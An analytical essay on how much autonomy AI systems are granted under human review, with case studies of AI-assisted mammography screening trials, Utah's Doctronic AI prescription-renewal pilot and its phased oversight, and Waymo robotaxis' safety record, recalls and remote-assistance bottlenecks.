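PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, gives an idea of what would happen if AI cleared some women without a radiologist. It covered about 462,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read each examination, but either could choose to use a viewer with AI. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" prompted the radiologist to look again if they had judged the examination normal.

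The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women where at least one radiologist used the AI viewer and 5.7 where neither did. The recall rate was about the same. This is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the result held under several other methods, but only random assignment could rule out such effects. Several members of the team work for Vara, the company that sells the software.

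The radiologists' findings among the examinations tagged as normal are the most useful result for setting an autonomy level. The AI group had 154,891 of these examinations. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer, or one for every 7,745 examinations.

Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read an examination tagged as normal, so finding one of these cancers took two radiologists about 168 hours in total. It also took about 400 consensus meetings, where radiologists discuss suspicious cases, and 95 recalls, nearly all of them false alarms. Among the other examinations, there were about six recalls per cancer. Under the cost rule from the first section, reading the "normal" images is worthwhile only if finding one more cancer early justifies the reading time, meetings and recalls.

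Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI alone had cleared these women. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. The two readers would have had 56.7% less to read.

However, the "normal" tag may have made the radiologists less attentive. Where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations the AI had tagged as normal, or one in about 4,300. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. The difference is only just larger than chance would explain, and it may be due to the radiologists choosing which viewer to use. But if automation bias did lower the count, human reading is more worthwhile than it looked. At the higher rate, finding each cancer takes about 93 hours of reading and 46 recalls. A programme that wants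 to measure the value of a second look should use readers who can't see the AI's tag.

A trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, tested the same idea more directly. As Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the researchers compared double reading with a strategy in which AI classed low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, and according to the trial's abstract, the AI strategy's recall rate did not meet the criterion for being no worse than double reading.

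The AI strategy found about 31 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women. The PRAIM calculation predicted 15% fewer recalls, but Córdoba had 15% more. The two programmes used different software and different readers, so a threshold that works in one country may not produce the same balance between cancers found and women recalled in another.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every examination in Córdoba went through both strategies. This was a good design because it exposed any cancer that the radiologists found and the AI would have cleared. It also meant that radiologists still read the images of the women the AI would have sent home.

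The largest trial under way gives AI less autonomy, keeping a human as the first reader. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes this British study, which is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader. In an earlier Swedish study, AI with one radiologist, and even AI alone, performed about as well as two radiologists (AuntMinnie, *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*).

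### What radiologists do with the AI's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that a radiologist who sees an AI's prediction should do at least as well as either one alone, since she can combine it with what she knows about the patient. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, and the experiment varied whether they saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the predictions did not. Confident predictions helped, while uncertain ones did harm.

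Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their judgement were based largely on the same image. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before either assessment, and the radiologist and the AI each put the probability at 70%. The combined probability is about 84% if their evidence is independent, but it should stay close to 70% if both assessments rely on the same feature in the image.

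Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. A meta-analysis of human-AI combinations in many fields points in a similar direction. This is an argument for learning to defer, which assigns each case entirely to one or the other.

In MASAI, radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment, because MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether assigning images outright would have done better still. MASAI's radiologists also used the system for more than a year and learned the results of their recalls. The advantage in detection rose from about 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest this may be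 because the radiologists learned to work with the AI.

How a screening system presents its findings probably matters too. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's marks only after reading the image, and in PRAIM, the safety net appeared only after the radiologist had called an examination normal, so in both cases radiologists formed a view before seeing where the AI disagreed. PRAIM's radiologists saw the safety net's warning 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and it will take years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

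MASAI's designers wanted the risk scores to influence the radiologists. They hoped low scores would lead to fewer false alarms and high scores would make radiologists look harder. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate, but it makes radiologists less able to catch the AI's errors on images with low scores.

### What the learning methods still assume

MASAI and PRAIM both used fixed thresholds on an AI score. Neither system learned which radiologists are better than the AI at which kinds of image. Learning this would require records of each radiologist's own answer and the true outcome for the same cases, and even a large screening programme has fewer of these records than it seems.

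A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 30 with cancer. If she catches 24 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The system would have to divide those 30 cases further to estimate whether she is better than the AI at finding tumours in dense tissue. MASAI had 16 radiologists and PRAIM had 119, so a system would probably have to pool their records and treat each one as an average reader, which would lose much of the advantage of learning to defer.

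Researchers are relaxing some of the assumptions. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) propose a system that chooses which expert handles a case and what information that expert receives. In screening, such a system could decide when a radiologist sees the AI's marks. The method can learn from records where some of the advice is missing, but it still needs one reference expert's results on every labelled record. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the problem of experts who vary.

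If AI cleared images alone, the programme would no longer have radiologists' readings to compare with the AI's, and random checks would rarely find a missed cancer. A 1% sample of the "normal" examinations in PRAIM's AI group would be about 1,550 examinations, and a radiologist would most likely find no cancer in them. The programme would have to rely on interval cancers to detect the AI's misses, and these can take two years to appear.

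By then, the software may have changed. The MASAI result published in January 2026 is about version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared that version with version 2.1. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. A clinic that installed the update and kept MASAI's rule would therefore send more of these cancers to a second reader without anyone having decided to do so. In this case the change is probably an improvement. However, both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the screening images from women who later had interval cancers.

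Scores can also shift when the software stays the same but the women or the machines differ. ScreenPoint had set up Transpara to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received a 10. As a result, fewer women than planned got a second reader, and the radiologists saved more time. In London, Google's software recalled too many women when it moved from old images to current cases at 12 sites, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*. Its recall rate stayed higher even after an adjustment. A programme can detect this kind of distribution shift within weeks just by counting scores and recalls, but a shift that makes the AI miss more cancers takes much longer to show up.

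### Who chose the threshold, and who bears the cost

In MASAI, the vendor calibrated the scores, and the trial's procedure determined which scores led to a second reading. In PRAIM, the software came with thresholds calibrated on older German data to tag about 60% of examinations as normal, and each radiologist decided whether to use it. The women had much less influence. Swedish women received information about the trial with their invitation and could opt out, which 172 of 106,106 did. Ethics authorities waived the need for written consent in Sweden and for informed consent in Germany.

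A missed cancer harms the woman who has it, while the programme benefits from the radiologist's time saved. But much of the burden of more careful reading also falls on women. On PRAIM's figures, having radiologists read 7,745 examinations that the AI considers normal gives one woman an earlier diagnosis and recalls about 94 others unnecessarily. Some women would accept that trade-off and others wouldn't, and neither the vendor nor a radiologist in a hurry is in a good position to choose for them. A public screening authority could at least decide openly how many unnecessary recalls to accept for each earlier diagnosis, and apply the same standard to everyone.

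Eisemann and colleagues want an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal implications, followed by guidelines that define when AI may replace one of the two human readers. The Córdoba researchers also want work on the legal questions raised by images that no radiologist reads.

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI-supported screening. It quotes Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, as saying that starting is fairly easy because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. A region that does only this will use the threshold set by the vendor or the trial. To check whether that threshold suits its own radiologists and patients, the region would have to continue having two radiologists read some of the images as usual and compare the results.

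## Prescription renewals in Utah: autonomy after a fixed number of checked cases

Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions by itself after doctors have checked its decisions for 250 patients. The breast screening studies, by contrast, covered hundreds of thousands of women, and radiologists still read every image.

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily set aside state rules so that companies can test AI products. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement. In this case that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, and both signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The state announced the pilot in January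 2026.

### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs whose prescriptions the system can renew. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, but the list also includes blood thinners. Each renewal can be for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

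A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks this against records from Surescripts, a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. It passes the case to a doctor if the case is complex or the information conflicts, for example if Surescripts shows a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

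| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires only 250 patients in total, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would mean 2,250 checks, since the agreement's drug list has nine classes.

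The agreement also lists what the company must measure in Phase 1, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state has since said that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase 2 begins, but has not given a number.

### What 250 patients can prove

If doctors found no failures in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2% by the 3/n rule, or 1,200 failures in 100,000 renewals. If they also found none in Phase 2, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 240 in 100,000.

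Even this is optimistic, because not every patient gets a renewal. In the first five months, the AI approved 72% of requests. If each of the 250 patients made one request, doctors would check about 180 approvals, and the bound would be 1.7%. Some patients come back for a second or third prescription, but those cases aren't fully independent of the first.

The cases are also spread over 192 drugs, and vitamin D renewals are poor evidence about blood thinners. A drug that accounts for 1% of requests would come up only two or three times, and after three cases with no failures, the failure rate for that drug could still be as high as 63%.

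The bound also gives renewing an unneeded laxative the same weight as renewing a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding. If a dangerous drug interaction affects one renewal in 2,000, the chance that it appears at least once is only about 12% in the first 250 renewals and 46% in the first 1,250.

Doctors can make the same mistakes as the AI, because they judge the renewal from the information the AI gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, both may approve the drug, and this will count as a success in the pilot. If the patient has a stroke months later, it may be hard to tell whether the renewal contributed.

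Doctronic also plans to use clinical outcomes to improve its AI, but the agreement doesn't restart the count after an update.

The company's evidence from before the pilot doesn't fill these gaps. Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of them and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases. Both of Doctronic's founders co-authored the study. More importantly, urgent care usually involves a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term treatment still suits the patient. According to the state's memo, this is where a patient's history matters most.

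### The first results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

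Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

Out of 100 requests, the AI would therefore approve 72, and a doctor would want more information about six or seven of these. The second doctor wouldn't approve about two of those six or seven either. The AI would pass the remaining 28 requests to a doctor, who would consider about nine of these referrals overly cautious.

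The record is therefore not clean, and the 1.2% bound doesn't apply. If 3% of renewals lacked information that two doctors would have wanted, there would be 3,000 such cases in 100,000, though wanting another lab result doesn't mean that the renewal would have harmed the patient. The 97% figure is also generous, because a renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor approved it. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

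Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1, with doctors reviewing every renewal before it went out. For Phase 2, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample. If the state has accepted the 10% sample, the evidence for Phase 3 will be much weaker.

### Easier access against a missed warning

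The state mainly argues that people go without medicine because renewals are slow. In its memo, the office cites estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, compared with $39 for a video visit. The office also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suppose. Doctors often approve them from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records.

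The comparison is fair, but the pilot hasn't yet shown that it prevents missed doses. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. An emergency refill covers a short gap, whereas repeated AI renewals could keep someone on the wrong treatment for longer, so the agreement requires patients to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

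In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that a doctor must reassess the patient for each refill. The American College of Physicians similarly said that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition. Drug Topics (2026) carried a more concrete objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI can't.

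The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answers the concern about Phase 1, but the board objected mainly to the later phases.

In May, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. It decided not to require access to patients' full health records, partly because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But in the same memo it asked for current lab results for blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, all of which were on the list. I think this weakens its argument considerably. By November, the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

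### Federal authority and liability

Utah can waive only its own rules. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that states govern the practice of medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that renews prescriptions could arguably fall under either. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. This is not approval, and the agency could still decide to intervene later.

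The agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact if a renewal injures them. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI. However, the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

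Utah has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The patient's own doctor may not know about the renewal, since Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. This makes the company's liability especially important, but Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

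### Changes in the later pilots

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. One, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. A hundred cases without an error only bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 3%, but the likely harm is dry or red skin, so a weaker guarantee may be enough. Nolla met the licensing board before starting, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

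August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, as Doctronic does, but the state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI will start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148, with clearer liability terms and outside evaluation. August AI also needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human review.

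### Earning autonomy on new cases

Utah's phases are an example of earned autonomy, in which a system gets more freedom as it shows that it performs well. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), lists validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. It recommends studying AI's effects on mental health through real-world trials with a "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". A clinical trial normally fixes in advance both the number of patients and the result that would count as success, whereas Utah's agreement fixed only the number of cases.

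*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that fixes both problems. It qualifies an agent together with the rule for when people review its work. A deployer first chooses a reliability target and runs the agent on representative cases. The deployer uses some of these cases to find the least demanding review rule that meets the target, then freezes that rule and tests it on cases not used to choose it.

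Chatrath and colleagues, who mostly work at the AI company Scale AI, tried this on 750 questions about patients' medical records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly by itself, and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two systems with similar error rates can need very different amounts of review, depending on how well the review rule identifies wrong answers.

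A target of 76% would be far too low for prescriptions, and the method still needs a realistic estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. But testing on new cases would prevent a likely mistake in Utah, which is judging a changed system by its old record. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, says the company can tune the system to approve more of the requests that it passed to doctors too cautiously, which make up about 9% of all requests in the early figures. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one had avoided, so the old record couldn't show whether the tuned system handles them safely.

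### Rules for widening and withdrawing autonomy

A sound rule for widening autonomy would define a failure and set the highest acceptable failure rate before anyone sees the results. Riskier drugs need stricter limits and separate counts. To show that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 fails, doctors would have to check about 3,000 renewals without finding a failure. If a drug is too rarely prescribed or too dangerous for that, a doctor should continue to approve each renewal.

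The reviewers need more than the AI's summary. Some should see the patient's full record and decide before learning what the AI recommended, and the state could add cases with known errors to their queue. The reviewers should not work for Doctronic. A doctor's review probably costs more than the $4 the company charges, so Doctronic has a strong reason to want fewer reviews. Any update that could change the AI's decisions should return the AI to Phase 1 until it passes a new test.

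Withdrawing autonomy also needs a numerical threshold. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't require it to act at any particular failure rate. Suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, doctors review 5% of them, and the state restores advance review whenever they find three or more failures in a month. If an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, this rule has about an 88% chance of restoring advance review in the first month. At the old rate, it would do so unnecessarily in only about one month in 70.

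With 500 renewals a month, however, a 5% sample is only 25 cases, so the same rule would almost never trigger. The agreement should require a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage. A single serious injury should also pause renewals of the drug involved while doctors investigate.

Someone also has to take over renewals when the AI stops. If thousands of patients rely on it and Doctronic no longer has enough doctors, withdrawing the AI's autonomy could cause the missed doses that the pilot is supposed to prevent. That risk would make the state reluctant to intervene, so before Phase 3 begins, it should require Doctronic to keep enough doctors available.

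## Robotaxis: driving without a driver, with remote staff on call

California, like Utah, requires a fixed amount of testing before an AI system may act alone, but it counts miles instead of patients. After that, a robotaxi company can build a far longer record than any prescription pilot. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company and part of Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Its cars still send requests for help to remote staff when the software has low confidence in what to do. One evening in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that some sat waiting at junctions in San Francisco.

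### Three stages and two agencies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. A company must test first with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary, and then without one before it can apply for "deployment", or commercial use. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company with ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

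A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. LexBlog's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) compares the CPUC's four programmes.

| CPUC programme | Safety driver in the car | Fares | Strangers may share a ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | No |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No | No |
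| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Yes |

SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, explains that a driverless permit covers a particular area and set of conditions that the operator identifies. The operator therefore proposes the limits of its cars' autonomy, and the state accepts or rejects them.

The 50,000 miles prove very little by themselves. By the 3/n rule, a car that covers them without a crash could still crash as often as once every 17,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, so the car could crash about 30 times as often as they do. The requirement ensures that a company has some practice, but the DMV's decision has to depend mostly on the safety case.

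### The crash in Tempe

The first stage also depends on the safety driver paying attention. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and something else, so it failed to predict where she was going. Uber had restricted the car's emergency braking to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was watching a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the crash. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have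 had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The board named the operator's distraction in its probable cause, but called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about that risk. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the video it had of its operators at work.

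The operator in Tempe may have been in a worse position than a programmer with approval fatigue, because she had nothing to approve and so nothing in the job drew her attention back to the road. Staying attentive is even harder in a better car, since the safety driver sees fewer mistakes. Removing the driver may therefore reduce safety less than it seems to, but a company can justify it only with evidence about how the car drives alone.

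### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving that evidence would take. Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive n miles without a death, where

n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

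This is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Less serious events happen more often, so testing for them takes less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, again if none occurred.

Waymo has driven distances that seemed far off in 2016. It was driving 2 million miles a week according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), and over 4 million by February 2026 according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At those rates, its total would have passed 275 million miles by about September 2026.

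That still doesn't settle the question of deaths, because the formula applies only if there were none. At least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving a Waymo car. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Waymo's software may not have been at fault in either crash, but the human death rate also includes such crashes. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 580 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly, so the total combines the records of many versions.

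### Waymo's safety record

Crashes with injuries are frequent enough to compare Waymo with human drivers now. In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By November 2026, it claimed 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any injury, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

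These percentages depend on the human benchmark. For a 2025 comparison that covered 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, based theirs on police crash records and estimates of the miles people drove in the same counties. They included only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile. They also raised the count of injury crashes for human drivers, because people don't report all of them to the police.

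The last adjustment favours Waymo, but it can't explain most of the difference. The usual federal estimate is that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the human rate by nearly half. If Waymo has 80% fewer injury crashes with that adjustment, it still has about 71% fewer without it.

Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment. The study did not compare Waymo with sober professional drivers, who may be the fairest standard for a taxi.

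Waymo employees worked on both comparisons, but outsiders can check part of the record because the company has to report crashes to the federal government. NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do, but there is not yet comparable evidence about deaths or about driving that the comparisons leave out.

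### Mistakes that a low crash rate hides

One of those omissions is freeways, which the comparison by Kusano and colleagues excluded and where Waymo began carrying passengers only in 2025. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. Robotaxi recalls are usually software updates that don't require taking the cars to a garage.

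Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May to work on the problem. After it resumed them, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV acted even though, according to Waymo, the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It still allowed the cars on city streets, and said it would lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

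The cars also drove past stopped school buses, which is illegal when a bus has its red lights flashing because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The fault was more in the car's goals than in its vision, and more confidence would have made it worse. The software didn't register a problem that would have led it to ask remote staff for help.

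Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and recalled more than 3,000 cars the next month. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the school bus violations had come after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating the violations.

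Waymo issued further recalls in 2026. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes one covering 3,791 cars that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. On 19 November, Waymo filed two more, over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where an officer directs traffic. The company was still working on the freeway remedy at the time, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators are also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under six before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

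All of this is consistent with the crash comparisons. A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still repeat one dangerous mistake in every car, since all the cars run much the same software. Regulators can use the average crash rate to decide whether to allow robotaxis at all, and the individual mistakes to decide which roads and situations to keep them out of.

### The power cut in San Francisco

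On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. The assistants advise the cars but don't steer them. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the United States and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

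According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

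Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times, though SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. After more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car by hand, and the city counted 63 such retrievals.

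The delays also affected people who weren't using robotaxis. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

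### Why a small queue turns into a jam

Suppose a robotaxi company has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Answering them all takes 30,000 seconds of staff time an hour, which would keep about 8 people constantly busy. If requests become twenty times as frequent, the company needs about 167 people.

Suppose it has ten people on duty, which looks like enough on an ordinary day. They can answer 1,200 requests an hour. During the power cut, each moving car asks for help every three minutes, so 60 moving cars keep all ten people busy. The other 940 cars are waiting, for an average of 47 minutes each. Even if requests only doubled, about 400 cars would be waiting at any moment, for 20 minutes each.

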